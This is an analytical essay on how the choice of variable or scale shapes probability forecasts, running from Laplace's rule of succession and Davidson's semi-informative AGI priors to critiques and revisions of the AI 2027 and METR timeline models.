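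A third approach is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy. As with pooling weights, the result depends on the scale. A reader's comment on *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes this point about an unknown probability, which an analyst could equally well write as odds or log odds. Measuring entropy relative to a background density m removes the dependence:

−∫ f(x) ln[f(x)/m(x)] dx.

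This is the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between f and m. If the analyst has no other information, m itself maximises it, so the analyst's choice of background m determines the answer.

Subjectivists such as de Finetti deny that ignorance determines any particular distribution. Coherence requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent across scales. The outsider may choose 1/2 or 1/8, as long as they use the same figure for the side and the volume. Unlike the other replies, this resolves the paradox without adding information. But it also means that two equally ignorant people can give probabilities that differ by a factor of four without either having made a mistake.

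According to *On Probabilistic Parametric Inference* (Podobnik and Živko, 2008), several statisticians, beginning with Jeffreys, have proposed as a compromise that since no prior uniquely represents ignorance, people should agree on one by convention, as they do with units of length and weight. The paper rejects such priors, arguing that they lead to inconsistencies. A convention would make forecasts comparable, but it gives no reason to expect them to be accurate.

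### Waiting for an event that has never happened

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and gave p a flat distribution from 0 to 1. The same method applies to an event that has never happened, with every trial so far a failure. Averaged over p, the probability of n failures in a row is

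∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

The probability of n + m failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m trials all fail, given that the first n did:

P(no success in m more trials) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With m = 1, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession for a run of failures. Zabell (1989), in a history of the rule and the debate over it, points out that the rule follows from assuming that every possible number of successes in a finite series is equally likely, without a continuous p or an infinite series of trials.

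If an event has not happened in 70 years of trying, the forecast for the next ten years depends on what counts as a trial.

| One trial is | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Ten years | 11.1% |
| One year | 12.3% |
| One month | 12.5% |
| A small unit of effort, if effort doubles every decade | 50% |
| A 1% increase in the time elapsed, counted from the end of year one | 3% |

The first three rows differ only in the unit, which hardly matters after 70 years. As trials get smaller, the chance approaches the new time divided by the total time, 10/80, and that ratio is the same in years and months. Effort isn't proportional to time, so using it changes the ratio. If the first decade's effort is 1, the first seven decades add up to 127 and the eighth adds 128, slightly more than half of the total. The logarithmic scale in the last row lowers the ratio, because going from 70 to 80 years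 is a small step on that scale.

### What the time-invariant rule repairs

The unit matters much more when the record is short. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists forecasting earthquakes in a region that has had none for ten years. If the whole decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. With yearly trials it gives 48%, and with ever shorter trials it approaches 50%. The seismologists have started from different priors without noticing. Before seeing any data, the one using decades gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and the one using years gave it 1/11.

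Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with events that occur at a constant but unknown rate λ. They require a prior for λ that doesn't depend on the unit of time, which leads to a density proportional to 1/λ, the same form as for the cubes. After S events in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is then

(1 + t/T)^(−S).

They apply the formula to large earthquakes in Chile. With data from only the three most recent, it gives a 62% chance of another within seven and a half years, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. With 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, the formula gives 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 60%. The prior has less influence than the data as more events are recorded.

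With no past events, S is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance that nothing will ever happen. The prior puts infinite weight on rates close to zero, and a record with no events doesn't rule those out. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one "virtual success", an imaginary past event, which makes the chance of no event T/(T + t). After 70 years without an event, the chance of one in the next ten is 12.5%. They also show that Laplace's rule approaches this formula as the trials get shorter.

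This removes the dependence on the unit of time, but adding exactly one virtual success is a further choice. Suppose the prior for the rate is proportional to λ^(v − 1), where v is the number of virtual successes. The chance of no event in T years at rate λ is e^(−λT), and its average over this prior is proportional to T^(−v). Dividing the value for T + t years by the value for T years gives

P(no event in t more years) = (1 + t/T)^(−v).

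The answer is the same in months and years for every v, so invariance to the unit can't determine v. One virtual success corresponds to a flat prior on the rate. Jeffreys' rule for a count over a fixed period gives half a virtual success, which lowers the chance from 12.5% to 6.5%. As v approaches zero, the prior becomes flat in the logarithm of the rate and the chance falls to zero. As in the cube problem, the answer depends on which variable is given the flat prior, here the rate or its logarithm instead of the side or the volume.

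An argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott leads to almost the same formula as Laplace's, according to a comment on *Limitations of Laplace's Rule of Succession*. Gott assumed that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the total duration. The total exceeds T + t exactly when the fraction elapsed so far is below T/(T + t), so the probability of this is also T/(T + t). Gott's argument adds little independent support because it also applies the principle of indifference, in this case to the fraction of time elapsed. Applying the principle to the fraction of total effort expended would give the 50% in the table.

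Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works poorly when the record is much shorter than the forecast, or when background knowledge suggests a long wait. Their rule would give a building that has stood for one month a 50% chance of coming down in the next month. But a forecaster who knows it is a building also knows roughly how long buildings last, and can use that as a scale.

### Years, researchers or computing power

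In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson tried to add this kind of knowledge to a forecast of AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI does not yet exist. Davidson asked how likely this person should think AGI is by the end of 2036, given that it had not arrived by 2020.

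Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 20%. Changing only the definition of a trial gives values from 14% to 71%, with the highest when each researcher's year of work counts as a trial. The starting date also matters, because it changes the number of failures. Counting from 1800 gives 7%, and counting from 2000 gives 43%.

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule was its starting point. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson replaced the initial 50% with a lower first-trial probability, 1/N. With one virtual success, the chance of success in the next m trials after n failures is then

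m/(N − 1 + n + m).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Davidson used the record of other ambitious research goals, transformative technologies and mathematical conjectures to settle on a first-trial probability of about 1/300 a year. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 16 years is then 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4%. This method also solves the problem of units, because an analyst who switches to monthly trials lowers the first-trial probability to match, and the forecast stays the same.

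It doesn't settle whether to count years, researchers or computing power. Davidson rejected counting researcher-years one by one. The number of researchers grows exponentially, so, as in the example of effort that doubles every decade, the chance of success in the next decade would never fall, even after a thousand years of failure. Davidson instead counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. A standard economic model of research partly supports this choice, because in it each 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage. But Davidson also had to assume that each percentage increase in technology has the same chance of producing AGI. That assumption puts the forecast on a logarithmic scale, and it rests on Davidson's judgement that the effort required is uncertain by orders of magnitude.

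Davidson assumed that a typical research field grows 4.3% a year and that AI research grows 11%. Each year of AI research then counts as about two and a half ordinary years, so the 64 failures become about 159 and the next 16 years become about 40. The chance of success in those 16 years is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

For computing power, a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop any AI system. Davidson estimated that the price of computing had fallen by eleven orders of magnitude since 1956, while spending on the largest system had risen from a notional $1 to $4.6 million. If prices fell by two more orders of magnitude by 2036 and spending reached between $100 million and $100 billion, the largest amount would grow by 3.3 to 6.3 orders of magnitude. Laplace's rule on this scale would give a probability of 16% to 26%. Davidson used a lower first-trial probability than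 Laplace's rule does, which reduced the central estimate to about 10%. Other methods, some of which started counting trials only when developers could afford enough computing power to match a human brain, raised it to 15%.

| Trials based on | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Davidson's combined estimate was 8%, falling to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson deliberately excluded all evidence about what AI systems can do, the evidence used in trend-based models of AI progress.

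The exact shape of the distribution mattered less than the choice of trial. Davidson tested the objection that AGI may require several separate achievements, which would make success in the first few years almost impossible. With the chance of success within the first hundred years held fixed, requiring two independent achievements raised the calendar-year estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%.

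The first-trial probability is harder to defend. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the method, notes that the choice of comparison cases makes a very large difference to the conclusions. A comment on its LessWrong copy calls the method useless, partly because research has no clear-cut first trial. That is too harsh on the arithmetic, since making the trials smaller barely changes Davidson's results, but it is a fairer criticism of the number 1/300, which depends on which past projects an analyst thinks resemble AGI.

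### Using the failures to choose between scales

A forecaster who can't decide between scales can give each some weight. The weights have to change as evidence arrives, or the forecasts become inconsistent. Davidson shows this with a button that makes a sound half the time under one theory and never under another. Someone who gives each theory a weight of 50% and never changes it puts the chance of a sound at 25% on every press. The chance of three silent presses is then 0.75³, or 42%. But that chance must be at least 50%, because the theory that the button never makes a sound has a weight of 50%.

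The absence of AGI by 2020 is the strongest evidence against the scales that had made its arrival by then seem likely. In one of Davidson's examples, a calendar-year rule and an aggressive computing-power rule start with equal weight. If the weights stay fixed, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 13%. Updating the weights for that evidence lowers the computing-power rule's weight from 50% to 23% and the forecast to 8.3%.

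Updating can also reverse the effect of an optimistic prior. Davidson gave a 20% initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible and varied the first-trial probability for the remaining 80%. Raising that probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowered the final forecast from 7.9% to 5.9%. With the higher value, 64 years of failure would be unlikely enough if AGI were possible that the weight on impossibility rises to 67%.

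This lets evidence influence the choice of scale, but not by much when the only evidence is that a single event hasn't happened. The initial weights are a matter of judgement, and Davidson set them by intuition.

A collection of many similar events would allow a better test. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs in practice* applies the rule to unresolved mathematical conjectures and plans to count how many have been settled after three, five and ten years. If the count falls outside the rule's 99% interval, the author will become more sceptical of using the rule in arbitrary fields. More solutions than predicted could mean that the prior was wrong, or that mathematicians had put in more effort than in earlier years. Recording the work done on each conjecture as well as its age would help to distinguish these explanations, because an analyst could then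 compare the accuracy of forecasts based on years and forecasts based on effort.

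## How much does the choice of variable move models of AI timelines?

Davidson's priors deliberately left out what AI systems can do, but trend models start from it. An analyst picks a measure of capability, estimates how fast it is growing and works out when it will reach a level that seems high enough to, say, automate programming. If the measure has to double n times and each doubling takes a time D, the wait is

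T = n · D.

The analyst usually isn't sure of D, so a computer draws thousands of values of D from a distribution, calculates T for each and reports the spread. The forecast depends on the distribution the analyst chose for D. The analyst could instead have described the same pace as a growth rate, in doublings per year, and chosen a distribution for that.

### Doubling times and growth rates

Suppose a milestone is 10 doublings away and the analyst thinks the doubling time is between 4 and 8 months. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the wait is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 80 months. The median wait is 60 months, and the chance of reaching the milestone within 50 months is 25%.

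Doubling times of 8 and 4 months equal rates of 1.5 and 3 doublings a year. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the median rate is 2.25 a year, which gives a median wait of 53 months. Arrival within 50 months requires at least 2.4 doublings a year, which has a 40% chance.

The two analysts agree on the range and on the number of doublings, but they hold different beliefs because, as with the cube factory, a distribution that is flat on one scale isn't flat on the other. A flat distribution for the doubling time gives the slower half of the range of rates a probability of two thirds, not one half.

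A lognormal distribution avoids this conflict. If D is lognormal, so is 1/D, because its logarithm is −ln D. If the analyst gives an 80% chance that the doubling time is between 4 and 8 months and fits a lognormal to that range, the median wait is 57 months and the chance of arrival within 50 months is 32%. An analyst who fits a lognormal to the equivalent 80% range of 1.5 to 3 doublings a year gets the same forecast.

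Whether all doublings share the same doubling time matters more here than the choice between rates and times. In these examples, each run of the simulation uses one doubling time for all 10 doublings. If each doubling instead got its own independent draw from the flat range of 4 to 8 months, the chance of arrival within 50 months would fall from 25% to about 0.3%, because fast and slow doublings would mostly cancel out. The analyst has to decide whether the uncertainty is about the long-run pace or about random variation around it.

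### The lognormal inputs of the AI 2027 model

The best-known trend model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes. It drew the doubling time from a lognormal distribution with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

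Peter Johnson, who examined the model's code, objected that a lognormal gives far too much probability to very short doubling times. He preferred an inverse Gaussian distribution, which describes how long a randomly fluctuating quantity with a steady upward drift takes to reach a given level. His objection was to the shape of the distribution, and switching from doubling times to rates would not have answered it, because the rates would have been lognormal too.

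Comparing each lognormal in the model with the inverse Gaussian that has the same mean and variance shows how much the shape matters. For the present doubling time, the two are almost the same. The chance of a doubling time below two months is 4.2% with the lognormal and 4.1% with the inverse Gaussian. The model's more complicated method also used a doubling time for a later stage of progress, and the two distributions differ more there because its 80% range is much wider, from 0.5 to 18 months.

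| Doubling time at the later stage | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than 0.1 months | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Chance of less than one month | 22% | 29% |
| Median | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |

Johnson was right about the extreme tail, where the lognormal has about twenty times as much probability as the inverse Gaussian. But the inverse Gaussian gives more probability to doubling times under a month and has a shorter median, so using it would probably have made the forecast earlier. Johnson later argued instead that the range is so wide that the uncertainty itself, rather than the estimated pace, produces the early dates. This objection is stronger, because an average pace means very little with a range this wide. The lognormal's mean doubling time is 8 months, but its mean rate is 10.6 doublings a year, or one every 1.1 months.

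The inverse Gaussian would also have brought back the conflict that the lognormal avoids, because the reciprocal of an inverse Gaussian quantity is not inverse Gaussian. It describes random variation in how long one doubling takes when the underlying pace is known, but the modelers were mostly unsure of the pace itself.

### Growth that speeds up

The simple method also allowed for growth that is faster than exponential, and gave this option a weight of about 40 to 45%. Under it, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D₀, the total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

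D₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = D₀/0.1 = 10 · D₀.

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the first doubling time, D₀. The model's median for D₀ was 4.5 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the time horizon would double only ten times in that period.

Of the model's two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months, and Eli Lifland thought it would need 10 years. Reaching these horizons from 15 minutes takes about 10 and 16 doublings, if a month is 167 working hours. The table shows how long those doublings would take before the model's other adjustments.

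| Required time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 80. That difference moves the forecast date by 28 months if doubling times are constant, but by only 8 months if they shrink. Assuming shrinking doubling times therefore makes the forecast depend much less on what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

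In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), the computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that the starting horizon matters just as little. The date of the infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, so starting from a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes would not change it. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the median arrival of a superhuman coder was still 2035.

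AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the pace depends on how capable the AI is. This is fair, since an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon is about 36 doublings behind one with a 15-minute horizon. If each of those doublings also took 10% less time than the one before, the weaker AI's next doubling would take 16 years and it would be 163 years from an infinite horizon. But it also means that the 10% figure and the first doubling time are tied to a particular point on the curve, so an analyst can't estimate them separately and combine them freely.

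The explosion looks much less dramatic when the pace is stated as a doubling time. After t months, the next doubling takes D₀ − 0.1t months, so the doubling time falls linearly and reaches zero at 45 months. Suppose two analysts agree that the doubling time is 4.5 months now and will be 4.05 months after one doubling. One extrapolates the doubling time linearly and gets an infinite horizon after 45 months. The other extrapolates the rate linearly, from 2.67 doublings a year to 2.96 and onwards, and gets 15 or 16 doublings and a horizon of a few years after the same 45 months. The forecasts differ by only about three months over the first ten doublings, which take 29 months in the first forecast and 32 in the second.

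It is hard to tell from past data which line to extend. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. This dependence on scale changes the forecast much more than the choice between a flat distribution for rates and one for doubling times, and using lognormals doesn't remove it.

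### Is the acceleration in AI or in the measure?

Any steadily rising measure can be relabelled so that its past trend is a straight line, an exponential or something faster. Relabelling doesn't change the dates on which AI systems reached each level. It affects a forecast only because the analyst extends the trend by a rule that is simple on the chosen scale, such as "constant doubling time", but complicated on another.

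AI Futures Project's main argument for faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon is explicitly about the scale used to measure ability. Because METR measures tasks by how long they take a human, an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, even though its abilities would still be limited. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power, the time horizon must reach infinity at a finite point, so at some stage it must grow faster than exponentially. By contrast, AI Futures Project expects the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI benchmarks, to grow linearly as computing power and algorithms improve exponentially.

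They also argue that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do. Going from a one-minute to a two-minute horizon mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 years mostly takes planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over between tasks. Progress should therefore become more sudden as tasks get longer. titotal doubts this for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones. titotal also rejects the idea of an infinite horizon, which, taken literally, would mean completing a task that would take a person infinite time. In their original write-up, they had conceded that the horizon might stay finite. METR grades an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person, and the AI's success rate may keep falling as tasks get longer.

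The time horizon also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times the figure for METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon is shorter than METR's by a factor of two or three. The horizon on the easily checked tasks is therefore 40 to 60 times the horizon on the company work, a gap of between five and six doublings, or nearly two years of progress at four months per doubling. Switching tasks isn't a change of variable, because an AI's horizon on one set of tasks doesn't determine its horizon on another.

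An analyst can test whether AI progress itself has sped up by checking whether the acceleration also appears on scales that have no built-in reason to curve upwards. Greenblatt (2025) gave doubling times for METR's horizon of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Going from 210 to 135 days is a 36% fall in the doubling time but a 56% rise in the rate, so the same acceleration can look larger in a headline that uses the rate.

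*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reported that the trend on other benchmarks had steepened too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, took this as evidence that the steeper trend in the time horizon wasn't the start of an explosion, because the other benchmarks weren't expected to explode. He thought companies had probably gained a temporary boost by scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error.

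The speedup doesn't seem to have been temporary. The faster progress at Anthropic that METR reported in November 2026 also appears on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The index doesn't have explosive growth built in, so the time-horizon measure can't fully explain the speedup.

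"Twice as fast" still assumes that a point on the index means the same at 160 as at 130. A claim about dates wouldn't need this assumption. If researchers could estimate how many months later Anthropic would have reached its current level without help from AI, that estimate would be the same on every scale.

### What the corrections to the AI 2027 model changed

AI Futures Project accepted some of titotal's and Johnson's criticisms and paid each of them $500. In the time horizon method with Lifland's inputs, the corrections together moved the median arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

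Replacing doubling times with rates could not have caused any of this 27-month shift, because the doubling times were lognormal. But one correction did concern the choice of scale. The model assumed that AI tools already made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the stages in between, the code interpolated the logarithm of this multiplier, which made the halfway value 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had intended to interpolate the logarithm of the extra speed that AI provides, which is the multiplier minus one. The halfway extra speed is then 0.87, the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, so the multiplier is 1.87.

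The two versions agree at both ends and disagree in between, as do analysts who fit curves on different scales. titotal found the problem by running the model backwards. For 2022, the model gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools had made research much slower. Interpolating the extra speed can't produce a multiplier below 1. This correction alone moved the median by nine months, roughly a third of the total shift, but that share is imprecise because the corrections affect each other.

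titotal's other criticisms mostly have nothing to do with the choice of variable. For example, the model treated the 10% reduction and the starting horizon as exactly known, and a graph that the authors had shared didn't come from the model at all. titotal also noted that the model's "exponential" growth was faster than exponential in calendar time. It was exponential only in "2024 months", the amount of progress that researchers would make in a month at the 2024 pace. If AI speeds up research, each calendar month contains more and more of these units, so the choice of clock matters as well as the choice of capability measure.

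### The successor model and its change of scale

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025. The new one predicts when companies will have an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. It measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power that developers would need to match a system's performance using the training methods of a fixed reference date, so better algorithms count as extra computing power. With the inputs set to their medians, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller speed-up from AI before that point, including the effect of correcting the interpolation.

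The successor kept the faster-than-exponential option, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, but made the size of that reduction an uncertain input with a median of 8% instead of 10%. The forecast remained very sensitive to the reduction. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that switching to a pure exponential, with Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, delays the automated coder by five years to 2034. A pure exponential with a doubling time of four months gives 2030. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the reduction alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

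In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo responded to new data by lowering the median doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months and the horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at the new pace. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

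In August 2026 the group stopped relying on time horizon alone. Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of this method, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, an automated coder's uplift at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

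Subtracting one from uplift before extrapolating it brings the forecast forward by a year. At the assumed pace, uplift itself is currently doubling every ten months. Growing from 2 to 20 takes 3.3 doublings, so an analyst who held that doubling time constant would get 33 months. This analyst would expect an automated coder in May 2029, while one who extrapolated uplift minus one would expect it in May 2028, even though they would agree on today's uplift, how fast it is rising today and the level required.

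There is a reason to prefer uplift minus one. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The uplift is then 1/(1 − f), so

uplift − 1 = f/(1 − f).

The right-hand side is f expressed as odds. If uplift minus one grows exponentially at a constant rate, the automated share therefore follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near zero and levels off at 100%. METR's simpler model assumes the same curve for the automated share of AI research, but as a function of effective compute instead of time, so the two groups use the same scale under different names. If the curve levelled off before 100%, the uplift would level off too, and simple extrapolation would give dates that are too early.

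METR's model also contains a choice between a rate and its reciprocal. It measures the speed of automation by how much effective compute must grow to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. The natural logarithm of this growth has a triangular distribution between 1.5 and 4.2. METR could equally have put a triangular distribution on the reciprocal, the speed of automation per unit of growth. If both triangles peak in the middle, the median growth needed is 2.85 in the first case and 2.21 in the second. At METR's current growth rates of fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for computing power, going from 50% to 99% automation then takes 5.1 years or 4.0 years, before counting the speed-up from automation itself. Even in a current model, an arbitrary choice like this can therefore change the result by about a year.

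Lifland and colleagues also added revenue as a scale. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for an automated coder. This agreement is reassuring because a forecast that depended on a quirk of one measure should change when the measure does. But the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

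METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used it to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The update then extended several trends to predict the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers.

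| Quantity extended | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extra research speed per point on the capabilities index | July to December 2027 |
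| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The predictions span about a year and a half. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such a system before 2029 at 50%, and by November all the authors expected one in 2027. The new evidence therefore moved the forecast by about as much as the methods still differ. This spread understates the uncertainty, because the methods share data from Anthropic and most ignore further speed-ups from automation.

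Lifland and colleagues warn that a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress is much larger than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so doubling staff productivity doesn't double the pace of progress. Converting one measure into the other requires a model of how research works. The two are easy to confuse in reports that mention only an "AI speed-up."

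### From computing power to dates

An older family of models starts from the computing power needed to train a sufficiently capable AI. Let C be the required amount, which is uncertain, and let c(t) be the largest amount that developers can use by date t, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. If c(t) never falls and developers succeed as soon as they have enough, then

P(T ≤ t) = P(C ≤ c(t)).

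The same identity between levels and dates applies here, with computing power as the level. Replacing each amount of computing power with the date when c(t) reaches it turns the forecast of required computing power into a forecast of dates. The faster c(t) grows, the closer together those dates are.

Suppose the required amount, C, is 10 times today's amount at the 10% quantile, 10,000 times at the median and 10 million times at the 90% quantile. This one distribution for C gives very different dates under different assumptions about growth.

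| Growth in effective compute | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 1 year | 4 years | 7 years |
| Tenfold every two years | 2 years | 8 years | 14 years |
| Tenfold every year for three years, then every four years | 1 year | 7 years | 19 years |
| Tenfold every year for six years, then none | 1 year | 4 years | Never |

A slowdown after three years leaves the forecast for those years unchanged and spreads the rest over a longer period. It also moves the most likely year. The density per year is the density per tenfold increase multiplied by the number of tenfold increases a year, so it falls to a quarter of its previous value when the slowdown begins. The density per year therefore peaks in the third year, although the median is seven years away. An assumption about spending on chips can be the only reason a forecast peaks in the near future.

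In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain, and used this to forecast a median of 2050 for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's later "full takeoff model" kept Cotra's approach to estimating the computing requirement but let AI speed up its own development, and gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that with the newer growth figures, the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The forecast moved about a decade earlier because the same progress takes less time.

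Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, estimates the requirement without reference to the brain. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains it as a game in which a judge reads scientific text and must decide whether a person or an AI wrote it. The better the AI, the more text an ideal judge needs to be 90% sure. A scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a language model's performance to the computing power used to train it, predicts that amount. Epoch then multiplies it by a factor for human judges, who use evidence less efficiently than an ideal one. If a human judge would need more text than a typical scientific paper contains, Epoch counts the AI as equal to a human scientist.

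Users enter a range for the human-judge factor and another for the length of text that an AI must sustain, because neither value is known. These ranges produce a lognormal distribution for the required computing power. Epoch removes the part that past training runs have ruled out, then uses projections of algorithms, spending and hardware to convert the rest into dates. The forecast was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

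The gap between the last two figures comes largely from the time axis. The probability rises from 10% to 50% in eight years, but gains only 29 percentage points over the next 67. The projections assume limits on how efficient algorithms can become and on what share of the world economy developers can spend on one training run. Once growth slows towards those limits, large differences in calendar time correspond to small differences in computing power. In the table's last example, where growth stops after six years, the probability of arrival levels off at 80%.

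The lognormal is a choice of scale here too, but it is easier to defend than a flat distribution over the amount of computing power. A flat distribution from today's level to 10 million times as much would put 90% of the probability of success in the final tenfold increase. Hardly anyone believes success is that unlikely before then.

The same conversion applies to time horizon trends. METR's horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while computing power also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growth in computing power drove the trend, so the horizon should be forecast from computing power rather than the date. Under OpenAI's projection of its computing power, AI systems then reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend is extrapolated by date. While computing power grows at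 a steady rate, the date and computing power fit past horizons equally well, and their forecasts differ only once that growth rate changes. AI systems that speed up algorithmic research would shorten the delay by making effective compute grow faster than the supply of chips.

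## Does making the answers agree improve the forecasts?

Suppose a person is asked how many years it will take for an event to have a 50% chance of having happened, and answers 20. Asked for the chance that it will happen within 20 years, the same person says 30%. The two groups in the 2023 survey of AI researchers differed in the same way about machines doing all tasks. An analyst can show the person the conflict and let them revise, adjust the two answers until they agree, or leave the answers unchanged and give more weight to people whose answers already agree. Each method rests on a different assumption about what caused the conflict.

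### Three repairs for one conflict

The analyst restates both answers so that the person can revise them. The first means a 50% chance within 20 years, and the second means that the median wait is longer than 20 years. The person can then settle on 50%, 30% or any other figure. Asking them to revise assumes that they know something the two numbers don't show. They may realise, for example, that they were thinking of a laboratory demonstration the first time and a product on sale the second. But they may also copy one answer over the other to finish sooner, which makes the answers agree without adding any information.

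Hess and Levine describe the second repair, which replaces a set of answers with the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. Using squared differences to measure distance changes both answers to 40%. Using the Kullback-Leibler divergence changes them to 39.6%, the probability whose odds are the geometric mean of the two original odds. The choice of measure matters more when probabilities are small. For example, answers of 2% and 22% become 12% with squared differences and 7% with the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

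An analyst who adjusts the dates instead of the probabilities has to choose a scale for averaging them. If the person's belief about the time T is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 for ln T, a 30% chance within 20 years implies a median of 33.8 years. Averaging this with the other median of 20 years gives 26.9 years. Averaging the logarithms instead gives 26.0 years, and averaging the reciprocals, which treats the medians as rates, gives 25.1 years.

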